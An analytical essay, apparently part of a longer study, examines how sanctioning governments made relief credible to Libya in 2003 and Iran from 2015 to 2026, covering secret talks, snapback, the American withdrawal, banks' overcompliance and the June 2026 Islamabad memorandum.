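Early in 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam asked British intelligence to help open talks with Washington about Libya's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Qaddafi suspected a trap, telling his foreign minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." He thought the Americans would then treat him as they had treated Saddam Hussein. Libya asked for non-aggression pacts, but the American and British negotiators at first insisted that it disarm before they guaranteed anything.

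Pauly argues that the two governments gradually found other ways to reassure him. They kept the talks secret from people who might wreck them. Bush gave the job to the CIA and did not plan to tell even his secretaries of state and defence. John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, had wanted Bush to include Libya in the "axis of evil" and learned of the deal only after its announcement. The governments also hid the talks from Israel, which nearly found out in April 2003, when a former Israeli prime minister walked into the breakfast room of a Geneva hotel where the CIA's Stephen Kappes was waiting for the Libyans. A British colleague hurried out to send the Libyans to another floor.

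The Libyans wanted proof that they were dealing with people who could keep their promises. When they asked to meet someone other than an undercover officer, Britain sent a senior diplomat with a pledge of good faith. Bush later sent Qaddafi a personal letter.

Washington and London also showed Libya what they already knew, so that it would have less to fear from confessing. In October 2003 they intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying parts for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. Instead, Kappes and a British officer, Mark Allen, took the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief. Seif later said this discretion convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

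Libya let in a team of experts within two weeks. It told them about its missiles and chemical weapons but still claimed that its nuclear work was only for power. In November Kappes gave the Libyans a recording of the head of their nuclear programme talking to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose black-market network had supplied it. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over a warhead design.

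Then American troops captured Saddam, and Qaddafi hesitated. In a phone call, he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he feared an American attack if he admitted having banned weapons. Blair replied that the United States and Britain would respond well to a clear admission and a commitment to disarm. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

### Did the invasion of Iraq frighten Libya into yielding?

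During the 2004 election campaign, Vice-President Dick Cheney gave the simpler explanation that Qaddafi had watched the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had given up his weapons five days after the Americans pulled Saddam "out of his hole". The timing of the capture does not support this, because Libya had already revealed its most secret nuclear work. The talks had begun shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Flynt Leverett, a former American official, dates Libya's willingness to disarm to 2001, when he says Washington told it to settle Lockerbie first.

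But Libya's conduct depended on more than whether it was offered fair terms. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid Khan at least $100 million for a complete enrichment plant. Blair wrote to Qaddafi about weapons talks in October 2002, and Seif made his approach only as an invasion of Iraq drew near. Sanctions were also hurting Libya. It was producing about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s and needed foreign companies to repair the industry.

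Fear of an invasion may well have led Qaddafi to negotiate. It explains less about the following months, when he kept importing nuclear equipment and admitted things only after the Americans and British showed they knew about them. Pauly's account fits this pattern better. In terms of the earlier inequality, the invasion of Iraq made punishment for defiance (*p*) more likely, and the private assurances made punishment despite compliance (*q*) less likely.

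The *BBC China* episode is ambiguous, though. Libya lost the centrifuge parts, so it had less of a programme to give up. The evidence was also a threat, and Kappes remarked in November that in other circumstances the secretary of state might have presented it to the UN. Much of the testimony about trust comes from Seif and from officials who helped make the deal, all of whom had reason to credit trust rather than fear. Pauly acknowledges little direct evidence of how Libya's leaders saw the efforts to exclude spoilers.

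### The intervention of 2011

An uprising against Qaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces tried to crush it. The Security Council imposed new sanctions that month and in March authorised force to protect civilians. The United States, Britain, France and their allies bombed Qaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him in October. By then, Libya had enjoyed almost seven years of general trade with the United States.

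Pauly regards the intervention as a broken assurance. In talks in 2001, the American diplomat William Burns told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change. Burns later wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the bargain on terrorism and nuclear weapons. The United States gave no formal written security guarantee. But Britain signed a joint letter with Libya in June 2006 in which each country promised not to use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of the other. Cebul and colleagues say more cautiously that the United States "arguably" went back on its assurances.

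The Obama administration seems to have overlooked the 2003 agreement rather than deliberately broken it. Pauly compared the memoirs of Obama and several of his officials, and found that the agreement hardly came up in their debates about Libya. Obama recalls a few younger staff members warning that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons. The discussion then moved on to support for democracy in the region. A future target may find this as worrying as deliberate bad faith, since it suggests that a new government can forget what an earlier one promised.

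Defenders of the intervention can reply that Qaddafi's attacks on his own people were a new event, unrelated to the weapons he had given up. The bargain had offered Libya an end to sanctions and better relations, and Libya had received both. The British letter used much the same words as the UN Charter's general ban on force, which does not apply when the Security Council authorises the action. This is a good defence of the decision to protect civilians, but a less persuasive defence of continuing the campaign until the government fell.

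### Ending sanctions and leaving a government in place

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two promises as one. The senders promised to end sanctions, and they did, though late. They also gave Qaddafi reason to believe that they would leave him in power, a vaguer promise that was much harder to keep. A target can see a sanction being lifted and benefit at once, whereas a commitment to leave a government alone has no end date, and later leaders have to keep it through crises that nobody foresaw. Few governments would promise never to intervene, whatever the target did to its own people.

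A target still has to consider both, especially if it wanted the weapons for protection. Qaddafi said in 1990 that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York. In the first section's example, the target valued its weapons at 4, and complying reduced the expected harm from sanctions by 8, so it complied. If the target also values staying in power at 100, and giving up the weapons makes it 5 percentage points more likely to lose power, disarming adds an expected loss of 5. The total loss is then 9, which exceeds the gain of 8, so the target refuses even though it trusts the promise of sanctions relief as much as before.

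North Korea has used Libya to make this argument. On 22 March 2011, a few days into the bombing, its Foreign Ministry said the United States had disarmed Libya with "sweet words" about security and better relations (translated in Workers World, *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*). The ministry called the bargain "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (news report reproduced by National Review, 2011). That September, the departing British ambassador said senior officials in Pyongyang had told him NATO would not have attacked if Qaddafi had kept his nuclear weapons (AFP, *Ex-envoy casts doubt on N. Korea nuke disarmament*, 2011). Qaddafi never had a finished weapon, so the officials were at least exaggerating what he gave up.

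The 2011 intervention cannot have been the original reason for North Korea's refusal to disarm. In January 2004, three weeks after Libya's announcement, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called it foolish to expect the country to follow Libya (UPI, 2004). North Korea then tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Libya's fate gave it a better argument for a policy it already had, and may have made that policy harder to change.

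Iran still made a nuclear deal in 2015. In August 2026, however, its top security official suggested that the country might reconsider its rejection of nuclear weapons because American strikes on Iran had strengthened the case for a deterrent, according to Iran International's *Iran security chief hints at nuclear doctrine shift after US attacks* (2026).

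## The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 to 2018

Iran still negotiated after Qaddafi's fall. On 14 July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), but most people call it the Iran nuclear deal.

The dispute was mainly about uranium enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken much further, into material for a bomb. A weapon needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Iran had reached 20 percent but denied wanting a weapon. From 2010 the United States penalised foreign banks and companies that did business with Iran, and in 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels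 a day to 1.1 million, and more than $120 billion of its reserves were stuck in banks abroad.

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. An interim agreement in November 2013 let each side test the other at little risk. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and installed no new centrifuges, and in return got access to $7 billion of its frozen money.

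### What Iran gave up and what it received

Under the final deal, Iran had to act before the main sanctions relief began. On 16 January 2016, IAEA inspectors confirmed in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) that Iran had done so.

Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,100, according to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). By the American count, it also reduced its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent, diluting some and shipping the rest abroad. For fifteen years it had to keep the stockpile under 300 kilograms and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. It removed all nuclear material from Fordow, an enrichment plant dug into a mountain. At Arak, engineers took out the vessel of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and filled the vessel's openings with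 concrete. These steps and the new inspections were meant to extend the time Iran would need to produce a bomb from two or three months to a year.

Iran could undo much of what it had conceded. The reactor vessel was unusable, but Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz, its main enrichment site, where inspectors monitored them. NIAC had predicted that temporary relief would lead to reversible concessions, and it largely did.

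The table compares the two sides of the bargain. The 2023 and 2025 dates follow from the timetable in *Annex V* of the deal.

| Date | Iran | United States | EU and UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Completed the nuclear steps that inspectors verified | Waived sanctions on foreign firms, revoked several executive orders and took names off blacklists | EU ended its main economic sanctions. UN ended its earlier sanctions resolutions but kept limits on arms and missiles |
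| October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA found all Iran's nuclear material in peaceful use | Would ask its parliament to ratify a permanent agreement on wider inspections | Would ask Congress to end the waived sanctions | EU would end most of its remaining nuclear sanctions |
| October 2025 | Would remain under the limits that lasted fifteen years or more | No further step | EU would end the rest, and the Security Council would close the case |

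The United States made the weakest promise in the deal. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) commits the EU to "terminate" its sanctions regulations, but commits the United States only to "cease the application" of its sanctions. Congress did not repeal its sanctions laws, and President Obama suspended their effect with waivers. Pauly notes that these waivers lasted between thirty days and a year. If a president did not renew them, the sanctions would return.

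Both governments put off the steps that needed a legislature. After eight years the American government would "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate" to end the sanctions for good. The president had to ask Congress, but Congress could refuse. Iran similarly promised to seek ratification of the inspection agreement, which its parliament could refuse.

The waivers covered only secondary sanctions, which target foreign firms that deal with Iran. Primary sanctions, which forbid Americans to do business with Iran, stayed in force, with exceptions for passenger aircraft, carpets and food. The US Treasury could license foreign subsidiaries of American companies to trade with Iran. Sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles also remained.

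### How the promise became believable enough to sign

Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, did not trust the United States. In April 2015, after the two sides announced the outline of a deal, he warned his officials that once the Americans had what they wanted, "they will laugh at you". Pauly argues that Iran signed anyway because the sanctions hurt badly and because American negotiators had dealt with several of Iran's reasons to expect the sanctions to continue.

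One fear was that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and impose it again under another name. Obama therefore kept the talks to the nuclear issue, but his officials had to decide which sanctions were nuclear. Gary Samore, who had coordinated White House policy on weapons of mass destruction, told Pauly that the sanctions system had "no mastermind" and had been growing since 1979. The United States had justified its sanctions on Iran's central bank partly by accusing the bank of money laundering, but Iran could hardly have used its oil income if those sanctions had stayed. The negotiators left the money-laundering label in place but unfroze the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions.

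The UN resolutions had also mixed nuclear and missile demands, so the Security Council replaced them with a new resolution that kept separate limits on missiles. Iran insisted on annexes naming the people and firms that would get relief. The deal also barred the senders from replacing the lifted sanctions with discriminatory regulations. The Americans wanted to call the relief "suspension" and the Iranians wanted "termination", so they settled on "lifted". The compromise helped them sign but hid a difference that would matter a great deal in 2018.

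In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iranian negotiators asked what would happen if a Republican won the next election. Richard Nephew, an American sanctions official, recalled telling them that American agreements had usually lasted and that the rest of the world would criticise a president who withdrew.

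The administration also negotiated with Congress over the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed that May by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. It gave Congress until 17 September to disapprove the deal. Obama could veto a disapproval, so opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses. This meant 34 senators willing to sustain a veto were enough to protect the deal, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 of the 100 senators in favour. Congress let the deadline pass without disapproving the deal. Pauly sees this arrangement as a way of managing a spoiler, and it worked for Obama's remaining sixteen months in office.

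The main test of compliance was whether Iran had completed the technical steps listed in the deal, and relief began when inspectors reported that it had. Iran therefore did not have to convince Washington that its intentions had changed, as Albright had once demanded of Iraq. It also did not have to confess fully to its past weapons work. Western governments already knew that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon until 2003, and the IAEA published that finding in 2015 while Iran went on denying it. "We knew, and they knew that we knew," Jake Sullivan, one of the American negotiators, told Pauly.

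Israel was another potential spoiler, because it might have bombed Iran's facilities regardless of what Washington agreed to. The Obama administration refused to give Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed for an effective strike, and sent senior officials there so often that an attack would have embarrassed or endangered them. Israel's debate over a strike had mostly subsided by mid-2012, around the time the Oman talks began.

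Much of the evidence for this account comes from American officials describing what they thought Iran believed. Other accounts credit Rouhani's 2013 election as president, or Washington's willingness to let Iran keep some enrichment. Pauly replies that the secret talks began a year before the election, and that by 2006 everyone involved could see that a final deal would allow some enrichment. The timing supports his first reply, but the second is less convincing because Iran had more reason to negotiate once Washington itself made the offer in private.

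### Snapback, step by step

The senders also feared that if Iran cheated after the Security Council lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto new ones. Snapback solved this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, instead of whether to reimpose them.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A participant complains to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sit | 15 days |
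| Foreign ministers consider the complaint, or a three-member advisory board does, or both at once | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion, which is not binding | 5 days |
| The complaining participant notifies the Security Council, which votes on whether to continue the relief | 30 days |

The old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, but none could block their return alone. The procedure would take 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend the early stages. The complaining participant decided for itself whether the problem was serious enough to take to the Council.

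Snapback was still better for Iran than the 120-day suspensions the Council had offered Iraq in 1999, because Iran's relief continued without a vote until somebody complained. Snapback was also due to expire after ten years, though UN sanctions returned in 2025, shortly before that date. But the Council had no equivalent penalty for a sender that broke its promise, so Iran's remedy was to stop complying, which risked bringing the sanctions back.

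The speed with which sanctions could return reassured governments but was a problem for investors, as was the later 180-day suspension for Syria. Suppose a company estimates a 10 percent chance each year that sanctions will return. A gas project that needs ten years to recover its cost then has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of doing so before they return. When relief is easy to reverse, companies may therefore decide not to invest, even if sanctions never return.

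The drafters tried to protect existing contracts by providing that restored UN sanctions would not apply to them retroactively. But work under those contracts had to be consistent with the deal and with the Security Council's "previous and current" resolutions, and snapback would restore the previous ones. The protection did not cover American secondary sanctions, which a president could restore without snapback by letting the waivers lapse.

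### The relief that arrived

Oil exports recovered quickly, and the Congressional Research Service found that they returned nearly to their level before the sanctions. IntelliNews reported economic growth of 12.5 percent in the Iranian year that ended in March 2017, almost all of it from oil. For the following year, the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) expected 4.3 percent, with the recovery spreading to other industries. Together these figures imply growth of about 17 percent over two years, the same total that Kahalzadeh gives in *The Economic Dimensions of a Better Iran Deal* (2025), a brief for the Quincy Institute. The Congressional Research Service gave a lower estimate of about 7 percent in each of 2016 and 2017.

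Estimates of the released money differ more. Kahalzadeh puts it at $50 billion to $56 billion, less than half the reserves the Congressional Research Service had described as inaccessible. Either way, Iran received substantial relief, and Khamenei's complaint that the United States was preventing the country from benefiting was at least exaggerated.

He had a better case on banking. Foreign companies did start to invest. The French oil company Total took on a gas project worth nearly $5 billion, and Renault and Citroën planned to put $1 billion into making cars. But large investments need banks to lend money and move payments, and many banks stayed away. In March 2018 the IMF (2018) expected continuing uncertainty to hold back both foreign investment and new links between Iranian and foreign banks.

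### Why banks avoided legal business

Overcompliance can be a reasonable choice for a bank. Suppose its Iranian customers would bring in $10 million a year, and a serious breach of American sanctions would cost it $1 billion in fines. The business is then not worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a breach exceeds 1 percent. The bank must also pay lawyers to check each customer, which makes small transactions unprofitable even when the risk is tiny.

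Foreign companies could easily violate sanctions in Iran by mistake, because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces that remained under sanctions, owned or influenced many businesses. American officials had spent years encouraging foreigners to suspect the Guards' involvement throughout the economy. Nephew wrote that they had tried to make the Guards and Iran "inseparable concepts" so that companies would avoid even legal trade. The warnings deterred companies before the deal, and companies continued to believe them afterwards. Nephew came to doubt that the effort had been worthwhile.

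Banks also remembered how Washington had enforced its sanctions. Before the deal, Samore had predicted that companies "stung by billions of dollars of fines" would not hurry back to Iran. American officials later met companies to explain what was now legal, but they could not order a private bank to take a customer or promise that the next administration would keep the same rules.

American sanctions explain only part of the banks' caution, and some banks would have refused Iranian business whatever the United States did. Iran's own banks were weak, and the government had not finished the reforms against money laundering and terrorist financing requested by the Financial Action Task Force, an international standards body. The IMF staff report, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *IMF Report on Iran's Economy*, treated failure to complete these reforms as a separate threat to Iran's banking links.

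### The American withdrawal

Donald Trump had called the agreement the "worst deal ever" during his campaign, but he did not leave it at once. The review act that had helped the deal through Congress required the president to keep certifying Iran's compliance. Trump did so at first, reportedly with reluctance and on his advisers' recommendation. By August 2017 he was telling aides he might refuse, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017). Companies now had to consider that sanctions relief might end at each certification deadline.

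On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and ordered the sanctions restored, although inspectors had not found Iran in breach. The United Nations' *Fifth Report of the Secretary-General* counted eleven IAEA reports since January 2016 that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA*, an inspection report finished sixteen days after the withdrawal showed that Iran had 123.9 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, well under its limit. Inspectors had visited every site they needed to, although the IAEA wanted Iran to grant access more promptly. The Jordan Times noted that Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a reactor coolant.

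The Trump administration objected mainly to the deal itself. John Bolton, the national security adviser, complained that it had not ended Iran's nuclear ambitions, missile tests, support for terrorism or regional expansion. The government then issued twelve demands covering "the entire range of Iran's threats". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020), the stated purpose of the renewed pressure was to make Iran negotiate a broader agreement. But months before joining the government, Bolton had publicly urged it to make ending the Islamic Republic its policy. Iran therefore had reason to doubt that meeting the demands would end the sanctions.

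Three months before the withdrawal, Israeli agents had stolen a large archive of Iranian nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented it in April as proof that Iran had lied, and Iran had indeed lied about its past weapons work. Pauly compared the published documents with what the IAEA had reported earlier and found more detail but few surprises. The archive was a good reason to distrust Iran's word, but the deal relied on inspectors because of that distrust, so the archive was a weaker reason to abandon it.

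The United States had restored all its secondary sanctions by early November 2018, less than three years after the main relief began. It allowed eight countries to keep buying some Iranian oil for 180 days, then ended the exceptions on 2 May 2019 (Katzman 2019). Kahalzadeh estimates that Iran's oil revenue fell from $48 billion in 2017 to roughly $8 billion in 2020.

### Europe's attempt to keep trade going

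European governments opposed the withdrawal and did not reimpose their own sanctions. American officials had expected this response to help Iran. Colin Kahl, who had advised Vice-President Biden, told Pauly that the Iranians believed the other powers would restrain Washington, and that an American president who broke the deal would be isolated. Trump was fairly isolated diplomatically, but most large European companies still obeyed his sanctions.

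In August 2018 the EU put into effect an update to its "blocking statute", a 1996 law meant to protect European firms from certain American sanctions. The update did little to change those firms' choice. A company with customers, lenders or shareholders in the United States could lose far more there than it could earn in Iran, and no European law could restore its American business. The company could also say it was leaving Iran for ordinary commercial reasons.

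Total gave up its gas project in Iran, and Renault and Citroën suspended their investments there. Siemens stopped seeking new Iranian business, and the shipping companies Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd ended their services. The Congressional Research Service knew of no EU country that bought Iranian oil after November 2018. SWIFT, based in Brussels, disconnected the Iranian banks that the United States had blacklisted, although the EU had not asked it to. Even Germany's central bank complied with an American request to block Iran from withdrawing $400 million in cash from a bank in Germany.

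In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany registered INSTEX, a company meant to handle trade with Iran without using dollars or the American financial system. The three governments at first limited it to food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions did not forbid anyway. INSTEX completed its first transaction on 31 March 2020, for about $540,000 of medical equipment, an amount Iran had earned from oil roughly every six minutes in 2017. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a $15 billion credit line secured on future oil deliveries, which might have made a real difference, but Washington opposed it and it did not go ahead.

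China kept buying some Iranian oil, so the American penalties did not deter everyone. They worked best on companies that had business to lose in the United States, which included most of the companies Iran had hoped to attract.

### Iran's response

Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for a year. In May 2019 it gave the remaining parties sixty days to shield it from the American sanctions and said it would otherwise enrich uranium beyond the agreed level, as SBS reported. They could not, and Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. It enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent, then 20 percent, then 60 percent. It also resumed enrichment at Fordow and produced uranium metal, which can be used in a weapon.

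| | The deal's limit | May 2018 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67 percent | 3.67 percent | 60 percent |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg, weighed as uranium hexafluoride | 123.9 kg | Almost 8,300 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | About 6,100 | At most 5,060 at Natanz, plus those at Fordow | 17,000 |

The last column comes from Kahalzadeh, who estimates that the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for a bomb fell from over a year to under a week. Iran's steps were gradual and mostly reversible, so at first they looked like pressure for sanctions relief. But no later agreement could erase the experience its engineers gained with advanced centrifuges.

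Pauly treats these years as a natural experiment. Iran made concessions between 2013 and 2015, when its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. By 2020 they were below half a million, and Iran was expanding its programme. In the earlier inequality, the penalty *C* had grown, but so had *q*, the chance of suffering it despite complying. The twelve demands also asked for much more than the deal had, which raised *v*, the value of what Iran would give up. Iran had also learned to evade sanctions, and could hope that Trump would lose the 2020 election. The comparison shows that a harsher penalty was not enough, but because so much else had changed, it does not isolate the effect of lost trust.

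### Would a treaty have lasted?

Critics of the deal thought its terms were too weak to last. Limits on advanced centrifuges would begin to loosen after about eight years, and the cap on enrichment would end after fifteen. Iran could also spend its new income on missiles and armed groups abroad. These serious objections help to explain why so few Republicans defended the deal. But the first important limits were not due to loosen until 2023, so the objections do not explain why the United States had to leave in 2018. Adding missiles and terrorism to the bargain would have met some of the criticism, but it would also have tied the demands together again. Trump tried that with much heavier sanctions and got no new agreement.

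The change of president better explains the timing of the withdrawal. The inspectors' findings had not changed, and Trump had promised before taking office to leave the deal. Still, a new president could leave so easily only because Obama had granted relief through waivers and executive orders, which he used because he did not have the votes for anything stronger.

Kahalzadeh adds that too few Americans had a stake in keeping the deal, since primary sanctions shut most American companies out of Iran. American exporters helped end the Jackson–Vanik amendment once they stood to lose business in Russia, and more trade might have given the Iran deal similar defenders. But aircraft makers had permission to sell to Iran, and their interest was not enough to save the deal, so trade would probably have had to grow much larger to change the politics of the deal.

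If the Iran deal had been a treaty, withdrawing would have been more embarrassing but probably still possible. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The Senate had approved both treaties, but neither president asked it to vote on leaving. An Iran treaty backed by 67 senators might well have lasted longer, but mainly because a deal with that much support would have been safer in any legal form.

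The support needed for a treaty did not exist in 2015. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller judges a treaty too high a bar when the parties are so divided. He suggests giving Congress a regular chance to disapprove such deals, as the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act did, so that more legislators feel involved. But Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, noted that the act let members of Congress allow the deal without going on record with a vote. This made the deal easier to start but left few of them publicly committed to defending it.

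Repealing the sanctions laws, as Congress later did for Syria, would have protected Iran more directly than a treaty, but not completely, because a president can also impose sanctions by executive order. Obama had revoked several such orders as part of the deal, and Trump reimposed sanctions with a new one in August 2018.

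## Iran, 2021 to 2026: demands for guarantees and a sixty-day licence

President Joe Biden took office in January 2021 hoping to rejoin the nuclear deal that Trump had left. In a speech that February, Ayatollah Khamenei said the United States would have to lift all its sanctions, and Iran would have to check that the relief was real, before Iran returned to the nuclear limits. In 2015 Iran had agreed to comply first and receive sanctions relief afterwards.

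Talks began in Vienna in April 2021 and continued, with long breaks, until September 2022. Iran refused to meet American officials directly, so European diplomats carried messages between the two sides. The negotiators spent much of their time discussing which sanctions to lift and which nuclear work to undo. Iran also wanted protection against another American withdrawal.

### What Iran asked for in Vienna

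Iran first wanted a legally binding pledge that later presidents would stay in the deal. Biden's officials replied that he could not give one, since he had no prospect of winning the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. In October 2021 he joined the leaders of Britain, France and Germany in declaring that the United States would stay in the deal as long as Iran complied. This promise covered only his own time in office. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress or its leaders could at least make a political statement of support. That month, a group of Republican senators warned Biden that his successor would probably tear up any deal he did not submit to the Senate.

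Iran also wanted foreign companies to be able to keep doing business there for some time if the United States left the deal again. American negotiators were willing to discuss a longer period for winding down business, by some accounts more than two years. This would have helped traders finish their contracts, but it would not have helped long-term investors. It might also have made withdrawal less tempting, since a president who left the deal would have had to wait for the economic pressure to build. But a later president could have cancelled the grace period too.

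Iran's third request was to store its advanced centrifuges at home under IAEA seals, so that it could quickly reinstall them if the United States broke its word. Iranian officials called this kind of protection an "inherent guarantee". Iran had installed many of these machines since 2019, and Western governments wanted it to destroy them or send them abroad, but they conceded more on this request than on the others. The drafts of 2022 reportedly let Iran keep many of the machines in storage.

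The talks failed for several reasons. Iran wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations and the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Washington judged Iran's last reply, in September 2022, a step backwards. Iran's crackdown on protesters that autumn and its supply of drones to Russia made a deal much harder for Biden to defend. Iran may also have found it useful to prolong the argument over guarantees while its nuclear programme advanced.

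### Retaliation in place of trust

Under an inherent guarantee, the target keeps the means to harm the sender if the sender breaks its promise, so it does not need to trust the sender's good intentions. Suppose a president would gain 3 units politically by restoring sanctions, while Iran's nuclear response would do 10 units of harm to the United States. If the president thinks Iran has an even chance of responding in time to matter, the expected harm is 5, which is more than the gain, so it is better to keep the promise. If Iran has destroyed its centrifuges and the chance is only 0.2, the expected harm is 2 and the president does better by restoring sanctions.

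The same centrifuges would also make it easier for Iran to cheat. In the second section's example, a sender would lift sanctions only if it put the chance of cheating below 0.2, so it would refuse the deal if the stored machines raised its estimate from 0.1 to 0.25. An inherent guarantee therefore reassures the target partly because it worries the sender, and it can work only if inspectors would quickly notice broken seals.

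The surplus centrifuges that Iran kept under the 2015 deal were already a guarantee of this kind, but they did not stop Trump from leaving the deal. Such a guarantee is less of a deterrent to a president who expects Iran to respond slowly or thinks that harsher sanctions will prevent a response.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

An inherent guarantee also fails if the sender can destroy it. Trump returned to office in 2025, and American and Iranian officials began new talks that April. By mid-June Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA's board had found that it had breached its inspection obligations. On 13 June, with negotiations still under way and the next meeting two days away, Israel attacked Iran. The United States joined in and bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. After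 twelve days of war, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors and kept them out of the bombed sites.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure. They offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for inspections, but the Europeans judged it insufficient. A resolution to continue Iran's relief won only four of the nine votes it needed in the Security Council. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also won four votes. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September.

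Russia, China and Iran called this illegal. They argued that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. The Europeans replied that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019 and that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020. The rules favour the Europeans, because they let each participant judge a breach for itself. The other side's complaint is stronger on fairness, because snapback gave Iran no remedy of its own.

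The dispute also made later relief harder to promise. Russia and China did not recognise the restored sanctions, but Britain and France did and could veto a resolution to end them. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) pointed out that any economic relief for Iran would have to go through this divided Security Council.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, three weeks into another round of talks, and killed Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and at targets in the Gulf states. It also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf, closing it to most traffic. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports.

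The US Treasury eased sanctions on Iranian oil even during the fighting. From 20 March to 19 April, a licence allowed the sale of crude already loaded on ships, according to *U.S. Sanctions Implications of the U.S.–Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not renew the licence because buyers had used all that oil, according to Republic World's *'Will Not Renew General License on Russian, Iranian Oil'*. Iran had made no concession for this relief and could do nothing to extend it.

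Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June. A senior American official read its fourteen paragraphs to reporters, and Axios' *READ* (2026) reproduced them. Iranian state television released a largely matching text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Transcript of Deal Between The US and Iran* (2026). The table separates the immediate promises from those that depended on later agreement.

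| Stage | American promises | Iranian promises |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Waive sanctions on oil exports and the banking, insurance and shipping they need. Begin lifting the blockade. Impose no new sanctions | Use its best efforts to give merchant ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days. Keep its nuclear programme as it was |
| During the talks | Release frozen Iranian funds, by procedures still to be agreed | Agree on those procedures |
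| In a final deal, due within 60 days unless both sides extended the talks | End all American and UN sanctions on an agreed schedule. Arrange a plan of at least $300 billion for reconstruction | Settle what happens to its enriched uranium, at least by diluting it in Iran. Agree on terms for future enrichment |

The United States promised to "terminate all types of sanctions", using a stronger verb than it had accepted in 2015. This was its largest promise and the hardest to keep, because it could not end the UN sanctions by itself, and King & Spalding warned that ending some American sanctions would require action by Congress. The law firm Steptoe, in *US Provides Temporary Iran Sanctions Relief* (2026), said the 2015 review act might also apply, which could delay relief while Congress examined the agreement. It was unclear whether the administration or congressional leaders thought it applied.

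The promise also covered sanctions over Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, though the memorandum mentioned neither. Legislators who cared most about those issues would have had to give up their leverage in return for nuclear concessions alone. Members of both American parties had already criticised the memorandum for its early relief and vague nuclear commitments, as Davenport (2026) reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

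Israel could also upset the bargain, because Iran could accuse Washington of a breach over something Israel did. The memorandum declared an end to military operations by both countries "and their allies", including in Lebanon. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it did not bind his country, and Israeli troops stayed in southern Lebanon.

### Two accounts of the order of steps

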